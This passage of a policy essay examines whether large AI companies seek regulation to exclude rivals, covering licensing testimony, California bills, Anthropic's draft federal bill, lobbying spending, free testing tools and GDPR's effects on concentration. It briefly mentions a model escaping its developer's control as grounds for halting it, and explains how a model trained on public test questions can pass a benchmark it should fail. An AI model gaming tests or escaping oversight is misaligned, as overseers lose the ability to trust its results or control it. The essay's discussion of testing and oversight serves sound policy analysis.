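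Altman also said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, and he warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six days later, he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that models below a significant capability threshold should need no licence or audit.

The testimony therefore fits the first prediction but not the other two. It still partly supports the claim, because a challenger would have needed a licence just as it approached OpenAI's level, and the wait could have been expensive. But the agency Altman proposed did not exist yet, and nobody had drafted the law it would operate under.

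Large AI companies disagreed about licensing. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licensing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead. Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to existing agencies. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that some of Meta's competitors wanted regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety.

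OpenAI had meanwhile been lobbying in Brussels for lighter rules. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that the company had sent European officials a paper in 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not itself high-risk but could be used for high-risk purposes. On that view, most duties would fall on the companies that used the model for those purposes, many of them small. This would have raised smaller firms' costs, but they were more OpenAI's customers than its rivals, and OpenAI's main gain would have been lighter duties for itself.

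### Positions on two California bills

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test, because in August 2024 the legislature was about to send it to the governor. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and that Congress should set such rules. The bill covered only models above a training-cost threshold, so it largely spared the small rivals these companies supposedly wanted to burden.

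Support came from younger companies. Elon Musk, who had founded xAI the year before, backed the bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for amendments, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Under the claim, one would expect established firms to support the bill and challengers to oppose it.

Amodei has since described these negotiations in a long post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all of them disliked it far more than they disliked most legislation. Anthropic, which then had about 500 staff, did not count as a large company. Amodei wrote alternative versions of the bill himself and tried to persuade the industry to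 soften its opposition, but the other companies decided that even an amended bill was too strict.

He also read public choice economics, which applies economic theory to politics, to see whether accusations of regulatory capture made sense. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics have little basis for applying the idea to AI. He has a stake in the matter, but his account of the large companies' hostility matches what those companies wrote at the time.

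| Company | Regulation in 2023 | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proposed licensing | Opposed | Asked California to accept federal or EU commitments as compliance |
| Google | Preferred existing agencies | Opposed | Helped fund the Chamber of Progress, which opposed it |
| Meta | Chief AI scientist alleged capture | Opposed | Called it a positive step once it was law |
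| Anthropic | Called for testing and audits | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. According to Amodei, the company had earlier written a stronger draft, but lawmakers had to compromise to get at least one other large company to stay neutral. This helps explain why the law requires so little of developers. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 without taking a position on the bill. It asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

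Anthropic's proposed thresholds have changed in the opposite direction from the second prediction. In July 2025 it suggested covering companies with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026 it wanted a revenue threshold of $500 million, which would exempt more challengers. Anthropic had outgrown both revenue thresholds by then, so the higher one would not exempt it.

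### OpenAI's change of position

Altman testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025, before the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, its chairman, asked about requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI, and Altman said such a requirement would be "disastrous". He also said that complying with 50 different sets of state rules would be very difficult. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House to override state AI laws and to offer developers a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

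The change in Washington is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's loss of interest in licensing than its competitors catching up. President Trump took office in January 2025 and opposed new regulation, so a call for licensing would have gained OpenAI little. If OpenAI had wanted a barrier in 2023, when it led by a wide margin, it would have had more reason to want one once challengers were putting it under pressure. Altman may also have meant what he said in 2023 and later changed his mind.

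That summer Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei publicly objected that the technology would change too fast for such a long ban and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate rejected the ban in July. The Carnegie Endowment expected large technology companies to keep pressing for freedom from state rules.

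OpenAI published a federal proposal in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical commentary on the proposal, finds that OpenAI specified preemption, which would free it from state law, far more fully than it specified thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. A company planning to exclude rivals would presumably have taken most care over the thresholds, since these determine which rivals must comply.

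### Political spending

Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and raised $125 million that year. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. The group wants one national framework in place of state laws, and the first candidate it targeted was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up separate committees for state elections, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million through them.

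In the same month, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei says the donation is meant to oppose Leading the Future, which had raised more than six times as much the year before.

Of these donors, only Anthropic's behavior fits the claim. Meta and OpenAI's president, who donated personally, gave to the opposing side. Andreessen Horowitz is harder to classify because it speaks for start-ups and has invested in hundreds of them, but also holds shares in OpenAI and xAI. Its opposition to state laws is therefore not simply a small firm's complaint.

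### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the reaction of Sacks, who thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Safety advocates complained that the bill was too easy on the leading companies.

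#### Who would be covered

Sacks focused on the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure. At the prices in the New York example above, a training run of that size costs about $14 million. Many start-ups can afford that, so he would be right if compute were the only test.

The draft also contains a revenue test of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic based the draft on its Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026). The framework's duties apply only to developers that exceed the compute threshold of 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

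The table applies the framework to the four invented developers from the discussion of the FRONTIER Act. It assumes that all their revenue comes from AI and that all their AI spending counts as research and development.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Average yearly AI spending | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $12 billion | $10 billion | Covered | Very large |
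| Challenger | $60 million | $667 million | Exempt | Large |
| Efficient seller | $700 million | $200 million | Covered | Lowest |
| Research laboratory | None | $1 billion | Covered if it spent more than its average last year | Lowest |

Anthropic's framework completely exempts the challenger, the company an incumbent would most want to burden, but the FRONTIER Act, which Anthropic did not write, does not. Unlike the federal bill and the state laws, the framework also covers a rich laboratory that sells nothing. If the draft dropped the spending test, leaving only the revenue test, that laboratory would no longer be covered.

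Sacks's word "eventually" has more support. Anthropic suggested adding a threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. That threshold could cover small developers, depending on whether the financial tests still applied. An agency would also review the criteria at least once a year and, unlike the FRONTIER Act's reviews, these could lower the thresholds as well as raise them. The $500 million figure would rise with prices, so inflation alone would not bring in smaller companies.

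For now, start-ups come under the rules mainly by growing. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that doubled every year would pass $500 million in the fourth year. The illustrative $5 million compliance bill would then be less than 1% of its revenue.

陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, nevertheless argues that compliance would be expensive for latecomers and cheap for established companies. The article names only five companies that currently meet the framework's criteria: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Most start-ups would not bear the cost of compliance, and those that did would already be large.

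The argument is stronger when applied to competition among the five companies. The framework would require safety frameworks, a report on each important new model and a risk report every six months. In 2025 Amodei noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies voluntarily. Making current practice law would cost such companies little, while a large rival that had done less would have to catch up. This could give Anthropic an advantage over xAI or Meta, even though both are well funded.

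#### Why safety advocates objected

Hashim (2026) sets out the advocates' case against Anthropic's draft AI bill in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess the leading companies' models, but evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

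The draft's procedure for stopping a model is also narrow. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, reach the damage or casualty figures in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

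The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
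| Evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Licensed, for the largest developers |
| Stopping a model | Several options, including a court order | Court order sought by Commerce | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary |
| State laws | Preempted narrowly, and only by a strong federal law | Preempted on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports; states could not suspend models over catastrophic risk | Preempted on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports |

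The draft is weaker than Anthropic's framework on evaluators and preemption. In June, the company had proposed that the government rate evaluators and that the best ones be assigned at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient reviewer. But Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of control and automated AI research.

These weaknesses count against the bootleggers claim. An incumbent that wanted to keep out competitors would make audits expensive and releases easy to block, since a large company can survive either better than a small one. Cheap audits and a high burden of proof for blocking releases help every developer the draft covers. Hashim's explanation is that Anthropic wanted protection from the executive branch, which had treated it capriciously. That motive is self-interested, but a smaller developer would benefit from the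 same protection.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within four days of publication. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. He said that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He said Anthropic had copied the damage and casualty thresholds from California law and was willing to reconsider them. It would also rewrite the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

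Cimino defended using a court because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz answered that some AI accidents are irreversible, so the government must be able to halt a model first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He concluded that Anthropic appears to have put its business interests first.

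In December, Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a finished bill, and its preemption was too broad. He wrote that he had not read it himself because the company was not yet seriously trying to pass it. He maintained that a court can be stricter than it sounds, because agencies with unlimited discretion often become lax, while those that must justify their decisions to a judge work more rigorously. He gave no example of such an agency, and his argument leaves Mowshowitz's concern about speed unresolved.

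Amodei now says Anthropic will support mandatory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, and a power to block unsafe releases. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so Anthropic may soon have to take positions on bills that could pass.

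### The case for the claim

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, used Yandle's term "bootleggers", meaning people who profit from regulation, for chief executives who want a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competition. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review the same year that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws.

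The evidence for these accusations is mostly that the companies would gain. That makes the accusations worth investigating, but it cannot explain why the same companies opposed SB 1047. Ng's point about open models is stronger. A developer that publishes its model cannot control what users do with it, so a rule that holds developers responsible for later misuse burdens open-source projects most. The leading sellers of closed models would gain from such a rule whether or not they had asked for it.

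Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case against licensing that does not depend on anyone's motives. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argue that training costs will keep falling until an authority cannot find everyone who needs a licence. They also argue that licensing would leave fewer companies in the market, so a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures in many products at once. This is a good argument against a broad licence, but a weaker one against duties that apply only to the five richest developers, because those duties do not stop anyone else from offering an alternative.

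The claim is also better supported in trade and security policy than in domestic licensing. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI described the Chinese start-up DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that threaten privacy or security. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. These policies have serious security arguments behind them and would also hold back some of the companies' most capable new competitors, a mix of principle and profit much like the one Yandle described.

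Anthropic's framework would require developers to watch for unauthorised distillation of their models, and would create channels for reporting it to the government and to other covered developers. Distillation can copy dangerous abilities without the original safeguards, but it is also one of the cheapest ways for an entrant to catch up.

### Research on capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about which outcomes would count as regulatory capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried mainly about absent or weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others, rather than about rules too strict for small firms.

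| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Management of the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Influence through the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers reflect what experts said, and experts can mention a channel often because it is easy to notice. The seventeen experts all work on AI policy, so they may share assumptions, and Silicon Valley investors would probably have given different answers. Still, the companies' later conduct fits these experts' concern about weak regulation better than Andreessen's concern about a cartel.

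Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding researchers independently of industry and making lobbying more transparent. Thomas Metcalf is less hopeful about remedies, arguing in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that the threat of capture is serious and that companies could also capture some of the most obvious safeguards. Bullock's warning about evaluators illustrates this. An outside audit is meant to make a regulator less dependent on the company, but it does so only if the company cannot choose an auditor because it is lenient.

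Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises Trump for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. Anthropic's draft partly supports Noah's second point. Congressional offices asked Anthropic, a regulated company, for legislative text, and the text contained preemption that Anthropic later called too broad.

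### Start-ups as an argument for large companies

Large companies often cite the interests of small ones when they oppose rules aimed at themselves. In 2024, Meta told California legislators that SB 1047 would endanger open models on which start-ups and small businesses rely. Microsoft had called for AI licensing in May 2023, but in November 2024 its leaders and those of Andreessen Horowitz issued a joint statement, *AI for Startups*, which asked governments to regulate only where the benefits outweigh the costs and to concentrate on misuse.

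In late 2023, the French start-up Mistral lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position and pressed for codes of conduct instead. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft a few months later, and some members of the European Parliament asked whether the campaign against strict rules had protected a European entrant or an American incumbent. Mistral had its own good reasons to want lighter rules, so the partnership does not prove that it was acting for Microsoft.

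The start-up argument can also be correct. A small company that builds on Meta's free model would suffer if regulation led Meta to stop releasing it, even if the law exempted the small company. Legislators can test whether a company is worried about start-ups or wants relief for itself by offering relief to small firms alone. A company worried about start-ups should accept that offer instead of continuing to ask for a general delay or for preemption. Meta's 2026 request to the EU went well beyond relief for small firms.

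According to Lawfare, Amodei, too, repeatedly asks legislators to reduce the hurdles for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. His request differs from Meta's because Anthropic's proposals would exempt those companies but still cover Anthropic.

### Motive and effect

Most leading AI companies want US regulation that is light and the same everywhere. The bootleggers-and-Baptists claim is mostly wrong as a general account of their aims. OpenAI supported licensing when it was only an idea, but opposed the first serious state bill. Google and Meta never backed licensing. The thresholds that companies proposed were generally high enough to exempt small developers. The companies do seek regulation that suits them, which is consistent with Stigler's theory, but keeping out domestic rivals does not appear to be their main purpose.

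Anthropic is a partial exception, because it has supported binding rules and paid for political campaigns in their favour. Its stated reason is concern about catastrophe, but it could also gain customers from a reputation for safety, or gain ground on large rivals that would find the rules more expensive. Its public conduct is consistent with any mixture of these motives. If it asked Congress to remove an exemption for smaller competitors without showing a danger that justified doing so, that would be evidence that it wanted to exclude them, but its framework supports such an exemption.

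A sincere proposal can still favour incumbents. Amodei wants waiting periods to slow the process by which AI systems help build their successors. If every developer had to wait six months at each new level of capability, the leader would start and finish each wait first, and a challenger six months behind would stay six months behind. If the rule covered only the leading companies, challengers could catch up while those companies waited, but some challengers might reach dangerous capabilities without the same checks.

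## Free testing tools and templates

Unlike an exemption, open compliance tooling can lower a small developer's costs without removing its duties. A government or foundation pays once for tests, templates and reporting software that every developer can then use.

A developer that builds its own test pays to build it, run it and interpret the results. If a public body builds one for everybody, each developer pays only to run it and interpret the results. Recent grants give a rough idea of the cost of building a test. The AI Safety Fund, financed by leading AI companies and philanthropists, gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, or about $333,000 each, mainly for research on testing models for dangerous abilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If twenty developers each paid for a project of that size, they would spend $6.7 million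 in total. One project would take 0.7% of the yearly budget of the small developer in the first section's example, and 0.003% of the large developer's.

### Inspect

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, released Inspect, free software for testing language models. Its licence lets anyone copy, change or sell it, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*.

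The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* divides a test into three parts. A dataset holds the questions, usually with correct answers or grading guidance. A solver puts each question to the model, and can also make it reason step by step or use tools. A scorer marks the answer by comparing text or by having another model grade it. In the documentation's introductory example, Chloe moves some boots from a bathtub to a pantry after Jackson has left the room, and the question is where the boots were at the beginning. A developer can run the same test on its own model and on competitors' models by changing one setting.

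The UK AI Security Institute also offers a library of ready-made tests, including most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. A start-up can therefore compare its model with theirs without rebuilding each test. The institute runs many of its own evaluations of advanced models on Inspect, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, so it has a reason to maintain the software. OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) describes the intended users as researchers, safety organisations, governments and leading developers.

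An Inspect result has no special legal status. The institute does not license models, and neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the American laws and bills described above treats an Inspect result as proof of compliance. A developer could still put Inspect results in a safety report, and an auditor could rerun the tests with the same software. That would leave the auditor to judge whether the developer had chosen the right questions and pass marks, which is harder than rerunning the tests.

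### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify in 2022 and made it open source a year later. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now runs the project. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and IBM among its premier members.

AI Verify combines a checklist of a company's procedures under 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight, with software that tests a model's fairness, robustness and explainability. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* shows how the results appear in one document that a company can give to customers. The software is meant for traditional AI, such as a system that scores loan applications.

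Project Moonshot, launched in 2024, tests applications built on language models. It runs standard benchmarks and helps with red teaming, in which testers try to make an application misbehave. IMDA is gradually adding the tests recommended in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). These voluntary guidelines draw on a pilot with more than 30 companies and cover inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts.

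IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for bias or data leaks, because what counts as a fair decision or a sensitive record depends on the application. A bank and a hospital, for example, would each have to write their own tests. Each company also sets its own pass marks, so a regulator can learn little from a good Moonshot score without knowing how the company chose those marks.

Financial regulation comes closest to accepting these tools' output. In April 2025 AI Verify absorbed Veritas, a toolkit for financial institutions. The AI Verify Foundation says these institutions can use the combined version to meet testing requirements of the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

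Other users get less assurance. The foundation and IMDA run a Global AI Assurance Sandbox, launched in July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026), which pairs companies with specialist testers. Regulators may take part, but companies should not expect them to confirm that a tested product complies. An EU sandbox, by contrast, ends with a report that assessors must take into account.

IMDA has also worked with the US standards agency NIST to map AI Verify onto NIST's risk framework, as AI Verify Foundation's *News* reports. The foundation's *Resource Library* includes a second mapping, to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. These mappings help a company reuse its work abroad, though they do not oblige foreign authorities to accept it.

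### The EU's model documentation form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, includes a template for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models. The template suggests 20 words for a model's architecture, 200 for its intended uses and 400 for the main steps of training. Tick boxes show which answers go to companies building on the model and which go to authorities, who see them only on request. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model documents only its own changes.

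Some entries on the form require measurements, such as the energy used in training. A start-up that reads the form before training can record these figures during training, which should be much easier than reconstructing them later. It must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale and normally answer requests from downstream companies within 14 days.

The form has firmer official backing than Inspect or Moonshot. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, calls the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and says signatories will have less paperwork than companies that prove compliance another way. The code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its 21 full signatories include start-ups such as Pleias and Black Forest Labs as well as Google and OpenAI, which suggests that small developers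 find it usable. But documentation is probably one of the cheaper duties, so the form may not save them the most money.

### Which costs the tools reduce

| Task | What free tools provide | What the developer still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Software and common tests | Computing, specialised tests and expert judgement |
| Documentation | A form and instructions | Measurements, record-keeping and updates |
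| Incident reporting | A standard form and published guidance | Monitoring, investigation and staff on call |
| Security | Published good practice | Secure computing, access controls and security staff |
| Outside audit | Shared criteria and organised evidence | The auditor's fee and any wait for an auditor |

Sharing test questions can save far more than sharing the software that runs them. Writing 1,000 questions could cost $200,000 if each took a specialist two hours at $100 an hour. Running them once as a simple test would cost $20 if each used 2,000 tokens and computing cost $10 per million tokens. Tests of AI agents cost more to run, because an agent may work for hours on one task. People also have to interpret the results. Singapore's pilot found human experts essential at every stage of testing, according to EDB, the country's economic development agency.

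A standard incident form saves a developer little work, because most of the work comes before anyone fills in the form. To meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, a developer needs staff who can notice a problem and work out what happened. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A start-up outside the group may have to discover on its own an attack that six competitors already know about. Sharing some of these warnings with smaller developers would probably help them more than another template.

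Free documents help even less with security. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies supply physical protection and cybersecurity along with computing power. This would spread the cost over many customers, much as a free tool does, but they would pay for it through their rental fees. A developer would still have to control which of its own staff could copy the model.

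Outside audits are the hardest to make cheap. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, warns that certification can be costly and put smaller providers at a disadvantage. It cites the UK government's comparison with cybersecurity products, where the cost and length of certification deterred many firms. Skilled testers are also scarce, according to EDB (2026). Singapore has responded with AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time and charges them nothing. This could bring more testers into the market and eventually lower prices. IMDA and the foundation also plan to pay part of the testers' fees for companies in the assurance sandbox. That would help small companies directly, but the subsidy would need continued funding.

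Software cannot yet replace the auditor. Heim and colleagues found that a cloud company can estimate how much computing a customer used, but cannot confirm that the customer ran a particular safety test without seeing the customer's code and data. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few existing resources cover the whole assessment process in a usable form, or come with evidence that they work in practice.

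Reusing evidence could save more than automating the audit. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which will write free specifications for assessing AI systems. Under its plan, companies building on a model can reuse the supplier's evidence that the model meets a requirement. A small software company might then pay to assess only what it added. A start-up that trains its own model would have no supplier's evidence to reuse, so it would gain less.

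These tools would cut only part of the small developer's compliance costs. If evaluation and documentation made up 40% of its $5 million annual cost and free tools halved that part, the developer would save $1 million a year, and compliance would take 8% of its budget instead of 10%. The tools would do little to shorten the wait for a licence, which could cost the developer more than the paperwork does.

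### Public tests and secret questions

A developer can train its model on a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting the questions from the internet. Suppose a model has memorised 300 of a test's 1,000 questions and can answer 80% of the others. It answers 860 correctly, or 86%, so it passes if the pass mark is 85%, even though it should have failed. The questions are the most valuable part of a test to share, but publication also damages them more than any other part.

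An authority can reduce this problem by publishing the software and a practice set while keeping the real questions secret. Inspect separates the dataset from the solver and scorer, so a start-up could prepare with the practice questions and the authority could then run the secret ones. Secrecy also matters for safety. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report describes about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons whose release awaits a review of whether the prompts themselves are dangerous.

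Keeping the questions secret shifts some costs to the authority, which must write new ones and test every model itself or through a trusted tester. A shared secret set would still cost less overall than China's approach, in which every applicant writes its own questions, provided the authority had enough staff to prevent a queue.

### Keeping tools current

AI testing changes quickly, so a free tool can become outdated and harm the start-ups that use it. A start-up might pass an old test and believe its product is safe, or spend money on a test that no longer matters. IMDA advises users to look for benchmarks newer than January 2026. Its guidelines largely leave agents, and systems that handle images or sound, to future versions. Some of the Singaporean benchmarks they recommend were still in development when the guidelines were published.

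Regular public funding is the obvious way to keep free tools maintained. Open licences help in part, since they let outsiders add tests or continue a project that its founder abandons, but outsiders have little reason to maintain dull parts such as reporting forms. A regulator that accepts a tool's results should therefore say which version it accepts and for how long. Even a current test covers only the version of the product tested. Under Singapore's accreditation scheme, an assessment does not cover later changes, so a small company that updates its product every week cannot rely on one yearly test.

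### Who writes the standards

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, their fees fund it and their representatives make up its board. One of its stated purposes is to identify best practices and support the development of standards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires new members to show that they have the resources to develop or deploy advanced models at scale. They also need a proven commitment to safety and must be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The Forum's revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Split equally among six members, that would be $500,000 each per year, or 1% of the small developer's budget. The admission criteria therefore probably exclude more start-ups than the fee does.

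The Forum says it does not lobby, but it does advise officials. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists comments on a planned NIST testing standard and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. The Forum's guidance can also gain legal weight indirectly. Lawfare explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate industry best practices. The Forum publishes much of what could count as best practice, so its members can cite documents they helped write.

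There are still good reasons to let the Forum contribute. Its reports are free, so a start-up can learn how the leading developers assess biological risks without repeating all their research. Its founding members also helped pay for tests that outsiders can use, including 322 questions on practical virology now available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Its work on some topics calls for more caution. In February 2026, it published a paper on adversarial (unauthorised) distillation, where its members' safety concerns coincide with their interest in stopping cheaper competitors.

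State ownership gives a public authority the final say, but it does not remove industry influence, since large technology companies are also premier members of Singapore's foundation. A similar arrangement could work for the wider standards body that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed at the G7 summit in June 2026. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes adding governments and civil society to the process and making the resulting standards binding.

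If standards became binding, entrants would have more at stake in the drafting, because they could no longer ignore a standard that suits only their larger competitors. Small developers would need seats on the drafting committees and probably money to attend, because a company with fifty staff cannot easily spare an engineer for months of meetings. They would also need a way to prove that a method other than the standard's is equally safe, as China allowed in its 2024 requirements.

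## Europe's data protection law and market concentration

The AI laws described so far are too new for their effect on competition to have been measured. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to study its effects. It governs how organisations use personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and it covers a shop with a mailing list as well as Google. A company doesn't need a licence under the GDPR, but it must have a legal ground for using the data, such as consent, keep the data secure, and let people see and correct what it holds about them.

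The law makes few concessions to small firms. For serious breaches, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €10 million could therefore, in theory, be fined twice that amount.

### An exemption with wide exceptions

The law's main concession to smaller organisations concerns record-keeping. Article 30 requires organisations to record what personal data they use, for what purpose, and who receives it. Those with fewer than 250 employees are exempt unless their processing meets any one of three conditions: it is likely to pose a risk to people's rights, it is more than occasional, or it involves sensitive data such as health information or criminal records.

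Almost every business processes personal data more than occasionally, even if it only pays ten employees each month or stores its online customers' addresses. An employee's sick note is health information, which the record-keeping exemption also excludes. In practice the exemption covers little beyond rare, harmless uses of data, and a firm has to review all its uses to find out which ones qualify. Even then it saves only the cost of keeping the record, because the GDPR's other duties still apply.

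### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and many of these vendors collect data about visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors than small ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

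Concentration can rise even when every vendor loses business. The usual index of concentration is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Suppose one large vendor has 50 customers and ten small vendors have 5 each. The large vendor has half the market and each small one has 5%, so the index is 0.275. If the large vendor loses 6% of its customers and the small ones lose 24%, total use falls by 15%, the large vendor's share rises to 55%, and the index rises by 18% to 0.326. The example is invented, but its results are close to the measured ones, so a difference in losses of this size could produce the change that Johnson and colleagues found.

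Google was the main winner in relative terms. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. All vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Less popular websites cut their use of vendors most. Websites outside the GDPR's legal reach also cut back, perhaps because running one version of a site is cheaper than running two.

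A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), concludes from the 17% figure that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly disadvantaged. That conclusion is broader than the data support. A small advertising company competes with Google, but a small retailer that uses Google's visitor statistics is its customer, and the figure does not measure whether the retailer lost out.

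### Apps

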